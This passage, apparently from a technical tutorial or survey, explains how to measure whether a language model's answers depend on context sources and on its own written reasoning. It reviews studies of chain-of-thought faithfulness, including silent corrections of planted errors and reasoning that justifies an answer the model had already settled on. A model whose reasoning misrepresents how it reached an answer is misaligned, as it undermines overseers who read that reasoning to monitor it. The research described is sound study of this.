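The simplest remedy is to score only "1931" after the prefix "It opened in". If the year is as probable after this prefix as it is in the model's answers overall, its probability falls from 0.96 to 0.95 when we remove the line about "it". The first three words then account for almost all of the 2.48 nats.

Measuring the probability of only the decisive token works when that token has no close synonyms. Suppose the response is "The bridge is not safe for trucks", and removing a style guide from the context makes "unsafe" more likely. The probability of "not" falls, although the meaning is the same. The answer may also be settled before the token a reader would pick as decisive, in which case the effect appears in the probabilities of the earlier words.

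A worse mistake is to score a decisive token in a place where the model would not have written it. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models multiple-choice questions. They checked whether the option letter most likely to be the first token of the response matched the option the model chose in its full written answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the two differed in 9.0% of cases for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model. On survey questions about public issues, they differed in 66.2% of cases for that Llama model. Chat models often begin with a word like "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the first token often doesn't state a choice. Scoring the first token can also lower measured accuracy. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token and 50.8% by its written answers.

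In a test that comes close to an attribution experiment, Wang and colleagues added a sample question to the prompt that ended with "Answer: C". The first-token method then gave C as the largest Llama 2 model's choice about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. First-token measurements would therefore have greatly overstated the sample question's effect on the written answers.

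These are older models, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger ones. An experimenter can also avoid the problem by scoring "1931" after the model's own words, but it returns if they add "Answer:" to the prompt and read the next token.

### Scoring one answer against another

A contrastive explanation explains why the model wrote one thing instead of another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation usually gives the most weight to the word just before the prediction. Contrastive explanations are more specific, and the explanation for "barking" instead of "crying" can differ from the one for "barking" instead of "walking".

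For a removal experiment, we can measure how far the source moves the model from answer b towards answer a. If p is the prefix, the score is:

contrast(a, b) = log [P(a | c, q, p) / P(b | c, q, p)] − log [P(a | q, p) / P(b | q, p)]

The contrast equals the drop for a minus the drop for b, so any effect that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor cancels. For example, if removing a line makes the model less likely to state any year at this point, and the probabilities of "1931" and "1932" fall by the same factor, the contrast between them is zero.

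The result depends heavily on the alternative. To see this, remove the whole note, and suppose that "1932" has a probability of 0.0001 with the note and 0.01 without it:

| "1931" against | Alternative with the note | Alternative without it | Contrast (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1928" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| "1930" | 0.04 | 0.08 | 5.19 |
| "1932" | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 9.10 |

All three scores describe the same removal, for which the plain drop is 4.50 nats. An experimenter who wanted the note to look important could report only the last score, and could just as easily make a source look unimportant by choosing a different alternative. For example, a sentence that gives only the decade the bridge opened, the 1930s, might raise the log-probabilities of "1931" and "1932" equally, for a contrast of zero, but have a large effect on "1931" against "1890".

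*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) treats this dependence as informative because it shows which alternative a part of the input is useful against. That is reasonable if the report names the alternative and explains the choice. It is safer to fix a rule for choosing the alternative before seeing any scores. PECoRe, by Sarti and colleagues, uses the token the model predicts when the context is missing, such as "ils" as the alternative to "elles". Comparing "1931" with all other tokens together also avoids a choice, and gives the change in log-odds, 6.79 here. But the other tokens include the first word of "the year 1931", so this comparison brings back some of the competition between wordings.

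Contrasts may also help show whether a claim came from a passage or from the model's memory, which removal does badly. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this on six models using AUROC, the chance that a claim from the passage scores higher than a claim from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out reached 0.541 to 0.667, and a contrast between tokens did clearly better. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 ablations per claim, reached 0.507, which is no better than chance given its margin of error.

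*Cited but Unused* says the results are weak because removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between them. The claim's likelihood can then drop only slightly even if the claim came from the passage, as also happens with facts that are repeated or already known. This is a problem when removal is used to test where a claim came from, but not when it is used to test counterfactual dependence.

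### Adding up the wordings

When the possible answers are few and short, we can list the wordings of each answer, score them all and add up their probabilities. No text on the list may be the beginning of another, because some responses would then be counted twice. For example, the probability of "It opened in 1931" would include that of "It opened in 1931, before the war". Scoring the end-of-text token with each complete response prevents this.

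Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the full set of wordings is rarely known, but their reasoning about unlisted texts still puts limits on an answer's total probability. Suppose that with the line about "it", the listed wordings for 1931 add up to 0.92 and those for other answers add up to 0.02. The total probability of 1931 is then between 0.92 and 0.98. If the two sums are 0.88 and 0.03 without the line, the total is between 0.88 and 0.97. Removing the line can therefore lower the answer's log probability by at most ln(0.98 / 0.88), or 0.11 nats. Even without a complete list, we can rule out a large effect on the year.

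The list has to include the wordings the model is most likely to produce without the source. If we collected wordings only from responses written with the line about "it", we might miss "The Velden bridge opened in 1931." The sum without the line would then be far too low, and the year would again seem to depend on the line.

ParaEval takes the highest score among an answer's wordings instead of the sum. This suits its purpose of testing whether a model knows a fact in any form, but the maximum can be misleading for attribution. If "The Velden bridge opened in 1931." has a probability of 0.70 without the line, the maximum is 0.60 with the line and 0.70 without it. The measured drop is therefore −0.15 nats, although the total barely changes.

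Another way to limit the wordings is to turn the question into a multiple-choice test and score the letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options with letters and adding one worked example put nearly all of the probability on the letters, but lowered the accuracy of some models trained only to predict text. The larger problem for attribution is that the model now answers a different prompt, so the score applies to its choice of a letter and not to the original response.

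For a paragraph with several claims, the possible wordings are too many to list, and sampling is more practical.

### Sampling responses and grouping them by meaning

The experimenter draws n₁ responses with the source and n₀ without it, and counts how many in each set express the original answer. If the counts are k₁ and k₀, the estimated probabilities are p̂₁ = k₁/n₁ and p̂₀ = k₀/n₀. The estimated effect is p̂₁ − p̂₀, with a standard error of:

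SE = √[p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/n₀]

For the line about "it", suppose the answer is 1931 in 96 of 100 responses of one kind and 95 of 100 of the other. The estimated effect is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.029, so an effect much above 0.07 is unlikely, but there may be no effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 3,400 responses of each kind. Large effects can be detected with far fewer responses. For example, removing the whole note lowers the probability of the year from 0.90 to 0.01, and 20 responses of each kind are enough to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.07.

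To express the effect in nats, we take ln(p̂₁ / p̂₀), whose standard error is approximately:

SE = √[(1 − p̂₁)/(n₁p̂₁) + (1 − p̂₀)/(n₀p̂₀)]

This fails if none of the responses generated without the source gives the answer, because the ratio then has a zero in the denominator. The first formula fails when all the responses agree, because it then gives a standard error of zero even though the answer may not be certain. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.84 would appear in all four of four responses about half the time.

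Sampling takes more computation than forced scoring, and the gap depends on the lengths of the input and the response. For an input of 2,000 tokens and a response of 50, forced scoring processes 2,050 tokens in one pass. To sample 100 responses, the model can process the input once, reuse the results, and generate 5,000 tokens. The total of 7,000 is only about 3.4 times as many tokens, but each response takes about 50 sequential steps, and someone still has to group the responses. Testing the full input and then removing each of 98 sources in turn takes 9,900 sampled responses, compared with 99 forward passes for forced scoring.

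Grouping introduces errors of its own. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares attribution scores with how often sampled responses match the original exactly. In one example, changing a word in the prompt replaced a garbled response containing "1997" with "The answer is 1997." Exact matching counts these as different, although the year is the same. Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of written survey answers, while a model they trained on 1,000 labeled answers got 99% right.

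Even a perfect classifier needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. If "the early 1930s" counts as the same answer as "1931", a source that only narrows the date to the exact year will seem to have little effect. The experimenter should settle such cases before looking at which responses came from which input.

Sampled answers can also depend on how the prompt is phrased. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models open survey questions 200 times under each condition and measured the entropy of the answers, which is higher when answers vary more. When Qwen2.5-7B named its main news source, the entropy was 1.65 nats with a fixed prompt, 1.70 with small changes to spacing and punctuation, and 3.38 with ten paraphrases of the prompt. Some of that increase may come from mixing ten prompts that each favor different answers.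 Answers to factual questions should vary less, but an experimenter who rewrites a prompt to remove a source should check whether a rewrite that keeps the source changes the answers as much.

### How well likelihood predicts a change of answer

An answer is at least as probable as any one of its wordings, so if one wording remains likely after we remove a source, the answer must remain common in sampled responses. For example, if "It opened in 1931." still has a probability of 0.55, at least 55% of responses must still give 1931. If its probability falls to 0.05, we can conclude much less, because the model may be giving the same answer in other words. The lower bound is of little use for long responses, since every exact wording of a long text is improbable.

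Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, compared the two measures directly. They used successful runs of Qwen3.5-9B on simulated science tasks and online shopping, in which the model reasons before each action. They removed the reasoning after a certain point and measured how much the log-probability per token of each later action fell. They also generated four new actions at the same point and counted how many were equivalent to the original. When the drop was small, the model generally recovered the original action reliably, and it did so less often when the drop was larger.

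This supports using likelihood as a substitute that takes less computation, but we can't infer from a general trend how often the two measures agree about a single action. The tasks are also a favorable case, because an action is a command and leaves less room for rewording than a sentence does.

The agreement looks weaker for free text. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) ranked parts of the input either by the log-probability of the original output or by the similarity between that output and the text the model wrote after a change to the input. The log-probability rankings clearly differed from those based on each of the several similarity measures they tried. They were closest to the rankings based on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words.

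Even so, the parts that ranked highest by log-probability also had large effects on the newly written text. For a small summarization model, this ranking did well whether Monteiro Paes and colleagues judged removals by log-probability, BERTScore or BARTScore. They therefore recommend log-probabilities when available. In their survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, significantly more people thought the BERTScore explanations were faithful to the model. Like other human judgements of explanations, these responses measure how plausible the explanations seem.

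Similarity between texts is an imperfect measure of meaning too. "It opened in 1931" and "It opened in 1913" share almost all their words but give different answers. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both the log-probability drop and BERTScore. Reporting both is useful because they can fail in different ways, but neither measures whether two answers give the same year.

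Comparing whole distributions of responses, as Li and colleagues do with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, doesn't separate wording from meaning either. They found that removing the sentence with the highest divergence also lowered the answer's likelihood the most. But the line about "it" has a divergence of 0.20 nats if we treat the original wording, other wordings that give 1931, and all other answers as three outcomes. If we combine the first two, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

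Some disagreement would remain even if every answer had only one wording. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that counting changed labels measures whether a prediction crosses a boundary, regardless of how far its probability moves. With two possible answers, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 lowers the log-probability by 0.55 nats without changing the most probable answer, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 lowers it by only 0.08 nats but does change the answer. Trinh and colleagues use a boundary of this kind when they judge passages by whether the model answers correctly.

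Because forced scoring takes little compute, we could score every source this way, then sample responses only for the few with the largest drops. This would correct the result for the line about "it", whose large drop would disappear once we grouped the responses by year. It would miss the old newspaper report, which supplies the year but has a drop of zero. Also sampling responses for a few randomly chosen sources with small drops would give some idea of how often the procedure misses a source like this.

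## Testing whether an answer depends on written reasoning

A removal experiment can also treat the model's own text as a source. Many models write several steps of reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. People who read these steps to check an answer or to monitor a model for unsafe behavior assume that the answer depends on the steps.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off early or inserting a mistake into it, then checking whether the final answer changed. Some models settled on an answer before the reasoning was complete. Later studies kept both tests, and several measure the change in the answer's probability instead of checking whether the answer itself changes.

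Suppose the note about the Velden bridge doesn't state the opening year. It reads, "Workers began the Velden bridge in 1928. Building it took three years." When a user asks for the opening year, the model writes three steps:

1. Work on the bridge began in 1928.
2. Building it took three years.
3. 1928 + 3 = 1931, so the bridge opened in 1931.

After these steps, the model gives the answer "1931" a probability of 0.98.

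### Deleting, replacing and cutting off steps

Let x be the input, r₁ to rₙ the steps, a the answer, and r̃ᵢ a statement that replaces step i. Three log-probability drops for step i are:

deletion = log P(a | x, r₁, …, rₙ) − log P(a | x, all steps except rᵢ)

replacement = log P(a | x, r₁, …, rₙ) − log P(a | x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, r̃ᵢ, rᵢ₊₁, …, rₙ)

cutoff = log P(a | x, r₁, …, rₙ) − log P(a | x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

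After a replacement, an experimenter can also discard the later steps or let the model write new ones. For step 2 of the bridge example, the results might look like this:

| Change to step 2 | Step 3 | Probability of "1931" | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | kept | 0.98 | 0 |
| Deleted | kept | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Replaced with "Building it took five years" | kept | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Replaced with the same sentence | written again by the model | 0.308 on average | 1.16 |
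| Deleted | deleted | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Replaced with the same sentence | deleted | 0.20 | 1.59 |

Deleting the step but keeping the later ones measures only what the step's own words add to the rest of the input. Here they add almost nothing, because step 3 repeats the three years and states the result. Replacing the step with a false statement measures the loss of the step together with the effect of the false statement, which contradicts step 3.

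When the model writes step 3 again, the score includes the effect that passes through the new step. Suppose the model accepts the five years in 70% of runs and writes 1933, after which "1931" has a probability of 0.02. In the other 30%, it checks the note and corrects the mistake, and the probability returns to 0.98. The average probability is 0.308.

Cutting off the reasoning before a step measures what that step and everything after it contribute together. A cutoff inserts no false statement, but it makes the model answer when it would normally have continued reasoning. A series of cutoffs also shows how the answer's probability grows. If "1931" has a probability of 0.25 with no reasoning, 0.40 after step 1, 0.80 after step 2 and 0.98 after step 3, the steps add 0.47, 0.69 and 0.20 nats to its log probability. The whole reasoning adds 1.37 nats, but each step's share depends on the order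 of the steps.

### Three scores and a training method

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured the replacement drop both with the later steps kept and with them regenerated, and also measured the cutoff drop. To replace a step, they searched about 350,000 facts and equations for the group closest to the step's topic and took the least similar entry in that group. The model then rewrote this entry in the style of the original step. The entries are meant to be irrelevant, but the researchers also prompted the model to contradict the step when rewriting, so the scores mix the effects of missing and conflicting information.

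The table shows some average drops per step, in nats, for models that had extra training on answers alone. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

| Model and questions | Replaced, later steps written again | Replaced, later steps kept | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |
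| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Cutting off the reasoning has the largest effect because it also removes the later calculations. The drop is usually smallest when the later steps are kept, and Swaroop and colleagues explain that changing an earlier step makes little difference when the last step computes the answer. Mistral-7B on SVAMP is an exception, likely because a model that writes its own continuation can return to the right calculation, while the old steps may no longer fit together.

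The result also depends on whether the log is taken before or after averaging. Swaroop and colleagues generate one continuation for each replaced step and average the resulting drops in log-probability. In the bridge example, the drop is 3.89 nats when the model follows the false step and zero when the model corrects it, for an average of 2.72 nats. If the probabilities are averaged before taking the log, the drop is 1.16 nats. The 2.72 figure measures the average effect on a single continuation, while the 1.16 figure measures how much less often the model would answer "1931".

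LIFT is also a training method. It uses altered reasoning with a drop between 0.5 and 8 nats and trains the model on the text after the replaced step and on the correct answer, giving more weight to larger drops. Below 0.5, the model had usually ignored or corrected the replacement, and above 8, the text was usually incoherent. Training raised the scores of all three models on all three question sets. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the drop when later steps were rewritten rose from 0.58 to 1.33 nats. The cutoff drop also rose, from 3.47 to 4.66, although LIFT doesn't train on cutoffs. The models therefore learned more than a response to one kind of edit.

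A higher score is not always an improvement. One question asks whether it would be unusual to play an energetic dance genre at a funeral, and states that funerals are somber and don't typically involve dancing. Before LIFT, all four of Qwen3-4B's steps scored zero. Afterwards, each of its three steps scored about 3.0 nats, which means that one irrelevant sentence lowered the probability of the correct answer to 5% or less, even though the question still contained every fact the model needed. The model had come to depend more on its reasoning and had become worse at recovering from a bad step.

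Accuracy also fell in some cases. When Qwen3-8B was trained without the correct answers, its score on GSM8K reached 3.14 nats, but its accuracy fell to 39%. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, a larger drop than chance would easily produce with 480 questions, although Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss with their normal settings.

### How influence changes along the chain

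In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether early or late reasoning steps matter more. They put an error such as "15 × 2 = 32" into one step, deleted everything after that step, and compared the model's confidence with its confidence after the intact reasoning.

Their measure starts with a margin m, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the margin is a contrast between the answer and its strongest competitor. The normalized logit difference decay, or NLDD, is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

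NLDD = 100 × (m with intact reasoning − m with the error) / |m with intact reasoning|

If "1931" has a probability of 0.98 and the next most probable year has 0.01, the margin is 4.58. If the false second step lowers "1931" to 0.20 and raises "1933" to 0.60, the margin becomes −1.10 and the NLDD is 124. A value above 100 means that a wrong answer has become more probable than the right one.

Ye and colleagues also divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's logits to make models comparable. The same constant divides all three margins in the formula, so it cancels out.

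Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, the average NLDD was 97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma 2 9B. Scores differed more on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. DeepSeek-Coder scored 84, Llama scored 21, and Gemma scored −52 while still getting 99% of the answers right. Gemma's negative score means that the reasoning affected its confidence in the correct answer, because its margin was smaller with the intact reasoning than with the version containing errors. Ye and colleagues interpret the score as a lack of dependence on the reasoning, but a lack of dependence would give a score near zero.

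For each model and task, Ye and colleagues looked for the step where an error had the largest effect. They place this peak 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and suggest that later steps contribute little. But the nine peaks range from 63% to 100% when calculated from the step counts they list. Two of the three peaks on PrOntoQA fall on the last step, so the suggestion about later steps does not apply to them.

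Deleting the later steps also makes the scores hard to interpret. In the bridge example, making the second step false and deleting step 3 gives a drop of 1.59 nats. Deleting step 3 accounts for 0.20 of this, because "1931" would have a probability of 0.80 after the two correct steps. The false statement accounts for the remaining 1.39. Ye and colleagues measure only the combined effect, and they acknowledge that a low score may mean that the steps before the error were already enough to produce the answer. Also measuring the drop with the later steps deleted but the altered step left in its original form would separate the two effects.

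### Patching hidden states

The tests so far change the text of the reasoning. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) leave the text in place and use activation patching to change the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. They run the model on a prompt with reasoning and on a prompt without it. They then run the prompt with reasoning again, but overwrite one layer's hidden states at the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning. Finally, they measure how much the log-probability of a given answer drops.

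Overwriting hidden states can disturb a model whatever those states contain, so the experiment needs a control. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. If D is the drop from patching the reasoning and C is the average drop from the control patches, their index for a layer is:

index = max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

They set the index to zero when both drops are tiny. They also clip every drop at zero, so a patch that makes the answer more probable counts as having no effect.

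Clipping can turn noise into an apparent effect. Suppose patching has no systematic effect but moves the answer's log-probability up or down by 0.10 nats at random, so the average drop is zero. After clipping, half of the drops are 0.10 and half are zero, so the average is 0.05. The control drops also average about 0.05, but comparing against them doesn't remove the bias, because negative index values are also set to zero. When D is 0.10, the index is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33. When D is zero, the index is zero. The average index is therefore 0.17, although the reasoning has no effect.

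That 0.17 is higher than the study's largest average for any model, 0.12. Because the index is a ratio, even random changes of 0.001 nats would give the same value. Averaging D − C over many prompts without clipping would let the random rises and falls cancel.

Control patches applied to the question underestimate how much a real change to the hidden states disturbs the model. Both prompts begin with the same question, and in these models a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position. The question's hidden states are therefore identical in the two runs, so overwriting them changes nothing.

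The comparison across models used 20 questions from StrategyQA. The average index was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason makes its answers depend more on written reasoning. But the reasoning in these prompts was made up of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, so the experiment tested how the models used supplied text rather than steps they wrote themselves.

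Clipping pushes the index upward, so it can't explain the results near zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that these may occur because the model has already copied the useful information from the reasoning to other positions, such as that of the answer, before the patched layer. Patching the reasoning tokens at that layer then has no effect, even if the answer depended on them.

### Removing shared concepts

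Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, September 2026) removed more specific parts of the hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Some features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as cultural heritage or exam-style text.

One study ran each model once with only the question and once with the question and the model's own reasoning. It recorded which features were active in both runs at the position of the answer. It then subtracted these shared features from the hidden state in the run without reasoning and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

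On five models and four question sets, removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features active in only one run. Removing the most strongly active features lowered it only slightly more. The effect was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B. Overlap alone predicted little about the size of the effect, which was large for 54% of answers with above-average similarity between the two runs, compared with about 50% of answers overall.

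A large effect shows that the direct answer depends on features that also appear after reasoning, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning. If a model ignored its steps and worked out the answer from the question both times, its hidden states at the answer would be similar in the two runs. They would share many features, and removing those would lower the answer's probability a lot. Wang and colleagues found similarly large effects when they removed the features in the run with reasoning, but such a model would produce that result too. They also included only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, which excludes cases where the reasoning changed it.

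### Counting changed answers

Other researchers still check whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence of the reasoning at a time and call the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity". They also show the model single sentences of its reasoning, each on its own, and call the share that produce the original answer "sufficiency". Neither test requires the model's probabilities, so they could include closed models among the 16 they tested.

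The deletions changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time when it judged whether texts were positive or negative, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's answer 91% of the time on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter individually.

Necessity may also be low because the steps are redundant, like the two notes that gave the same opening year. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out by arguing that if the reasoning contains k independent routes to the answer, deleting a step can change the answer in at most 1/k of cases. For GPT-5.4, they conclude that k would have to be at least 1,000, which is implausible.

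The conclusion reverses the inequality. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by necessity. A necessity of 0.1% therefore means that k is at most 1,000, so k could be 2. Two independent routes are enough to make necessity zero, since no single deletion can block both. The redundancy explanation remains possible, and testing it would require deleting several steps together.

High necessity scores can also mislead. On the same sentiment task, deleting a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time, and a single sentence brought back the original answer only 1.6% of the time. A model guessing between the two possible answers would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched far less often in both tests, which suggests that many runs ended without a readable answer, and the test would count those as changes. Its high necessity score on this task is therefore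 weak evidence that its answers depend on its reasoning steps.

Resampling avoids leaving a gap in the reasoning. The experimenter cuts the reasoning off just before a step, lets the model write a new step and everything after it, and repeats this many times to see how the answers vary. Basu and Chakraborty report that Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used 100 continuations in *Thought Anchors* and found that planning and backtracking sentences matter most.

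For step 2 of the bridge example, most continuations would restate that building took three years, because the fact is in the note. Resampling would then show little effect, even though the answer depends on it. To test that dependence, an experimenter would compare only the continuations that omitted or changed the fact.

### Planted errors and silent corrections

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) insert a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Their 7,186 test cases cover seven kinds of task, including math, code and legal questions. Another language model then reads the output and records which answer each part supports.

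Han and colleagues call the model faithful in a test case if two conditions hold. The output must be consistent, meaning that each part supports the same answer as the part before it or explains the change. The planted argument must also have an influence, changing what the model's new reasoning or final answer supports.

On average, the 12 open models met both conditions in about half of cases. The rate was 73% for Qwen3-32B and 26% for Magistral-Small. Across tasks, it ranged from 24% for code to 70% for legal questions. Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted error. In a silent correction, for example, the model continues from the flawed argument but gives its original answer without mentioning the flaw.

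Under the influence condition, a model counts as unfaithful if it points out the planted error, reasons correctly and returns to its original answer, because it has changed neither its reasoning nor its answer. Yet it clearly took the planted text into account, and most users would want it to respond this way.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, to a model that had already learned from written examples lowered the rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Basu and Chakraborty conclude nearly the opposite, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes steps matter more. Their models also differ in many other ways, so Han and colleagues provide better evidence about training. The two studies also measure different things, and reinforcement learning could make a model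 both more dependent on its own steps and quicker to correct a planted error without saying so.

### Why the tests disagree

Likelihood tests and tests based on changed answers can disagree about the same step for several reasons. One is that later steps may restate what the experimenter deleted. In the bridge example, deleting step 2 but keeping step 3 lowers the answer's log-likelihood by 0.01 nats. Replacing step 2 with a false version and having the model write the rest again changes the answer in about 70% of runs.

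Repair can instead make a test based on changed answers understate a step's influence. If the model answers immediately after the false second step, the probability of "1931" falls to 0.20. A better model might correct the error in 95% of its continuations and give the right answer. The test would then find almost no influence, although the false step had a large effect before the model corrected it.

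The answer may also have been nearly certain to begin with. Its probability can then fall noticeably while it remains the most probable answer, so a test with greedy decoding shows no change. If the answer was nearly certain because the model had already learned the year, both kinds of test will show that the steps hardly matter.

Providers of closed models often prevent anyone from editing the reasoning directly, so an experimenter has to paste the altered steps into a message. When Han and colleagues tried this, the models frequently treated the text as something the user had written. Such a test measures how a model responds to a user's argument, which may differ from how it uses its own reasoning.

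### When a document acts through the reasoning

Written reasoning also makes it harder to measure reliance on the documents in the context. By the time the model answers, it has already copied the relevant facts from the note into its steps. The table shows the probability of "1931" with and without each of them:

| | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Note kept | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Note removed | 0.97 | 0.01 |

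If we remove the note but keep the reasoning fixed, the answer's log-probability drops by only 0.01 nats. If we remove both, it drops by 4.58 nats. The 0.01 nats is the note's direct effect, which excludes its effect through the reasoning (the mediator), even though the model could not have written that reasoning without the note. A method that scores documents and reasoning side by side, as AT2 can, would therefore give the reasoning a high score and the note a score near zero.

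Swaroop and colleagues found that replacing an early step usually has less effect when the later steps stay fixed, which is the same masking, but between steps. The experiment by Macar and colleagues, in which pasted reasoning carried the influence of a missing hint, is closer to the case of a document. Neither study measures how much of a document's influence typically passes through reasoning.

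The remedies are the same as for a fact that a response repeats. We can remove the note and let the model reason again, or score the reasoning and the answer as one span, which includes the first mention of 1928.

### Explanations that fit the answer

Sometimes the explanation comes after the answer, as in "It opened in 1931, because work began in 1928 and took three years." The model computes the probability of "1931" before it writes the explanation, so deleting the explanation does not change that probability, however sensible the explanation is.

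The explanation may still have a high probability given the answer, say 0.60, which shows that it fits the answer. We can find out how much it depends on the answer by changing the year. If we make the model begin with "It opened in 1940, because", the continuation "work began in 1937 and took three years" might have a probability of 0.50. In that case, the model adapts its explanation to the year it has just given.

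Bayes' rule shows why a strong association can't settle the direction. For an explanation e and an answer a:

P(e | x, a) / P(e | x) = P(a | x, e) / P(a | x)

If the answer makes the explanation more probable, the explanation makes the answer more probable by the same factor. This is true whether the explanation led to the answer, the answer led to the explanation, or an earlier note led to both, so it can't show which of these happened. In a language model, the two factors can also differ, because the model computes one from text with the answer first and the other from text with the explanation first. To test whether the answer relies on reasoning, we have to change the reasoning that came before the answer and then score the answer again.

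Reasoning written before an answer can still be an after-the-fact justification if the model had effectively settled on the answer from the question. To look for such cases, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models. The experts judged over 300 of them unfaithful, and attributed 42% of these to justification of a predetermined answer and most of the rest to breaks in the logic. They relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps. Their close agreement shows that people can recognize these signs consistently, but it doesn't show that the signs reveal how the model reached its answer.

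The difference is easier to see in a model trained from scratch on a simple task. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small models on two million chains such as "2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96". The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96.

A model can compute the final number from the middle step or directly from the original expression. Both ways produce the same correct chain, and both can give the answer 96 a probability close to 1, so checking the chain for consistency can't distinguish them. If the experimenter changes the middle step to "30 − 19", a model that uses this step will answer 11, and its log-probability for 96 will fall sharply. A model that skips the step will still answer 96, with nearly the same log-probability as before.

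Wang, Alazali and Zhong put random errors into the training data to see whether the models would learn to use the middle step or skip it. With few or no errors, the models used it, even though skipping it would have predicted error-free data just as well. The researchers argue that training favors the simpler rule, and using the middle step requires one operation instead of two. Once errors in the middle step became frequent enough, the models learned to skip it. The threshold depended on how often the original expression also contained errors.

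At moderate error rates, a single model could first learn to follow the middle step during training, then give less certain answers for a period, and finally learn to ignore the step. These models have only three layers and reason in a single step, so the error rates at which they switched are weak evidence about large language models.
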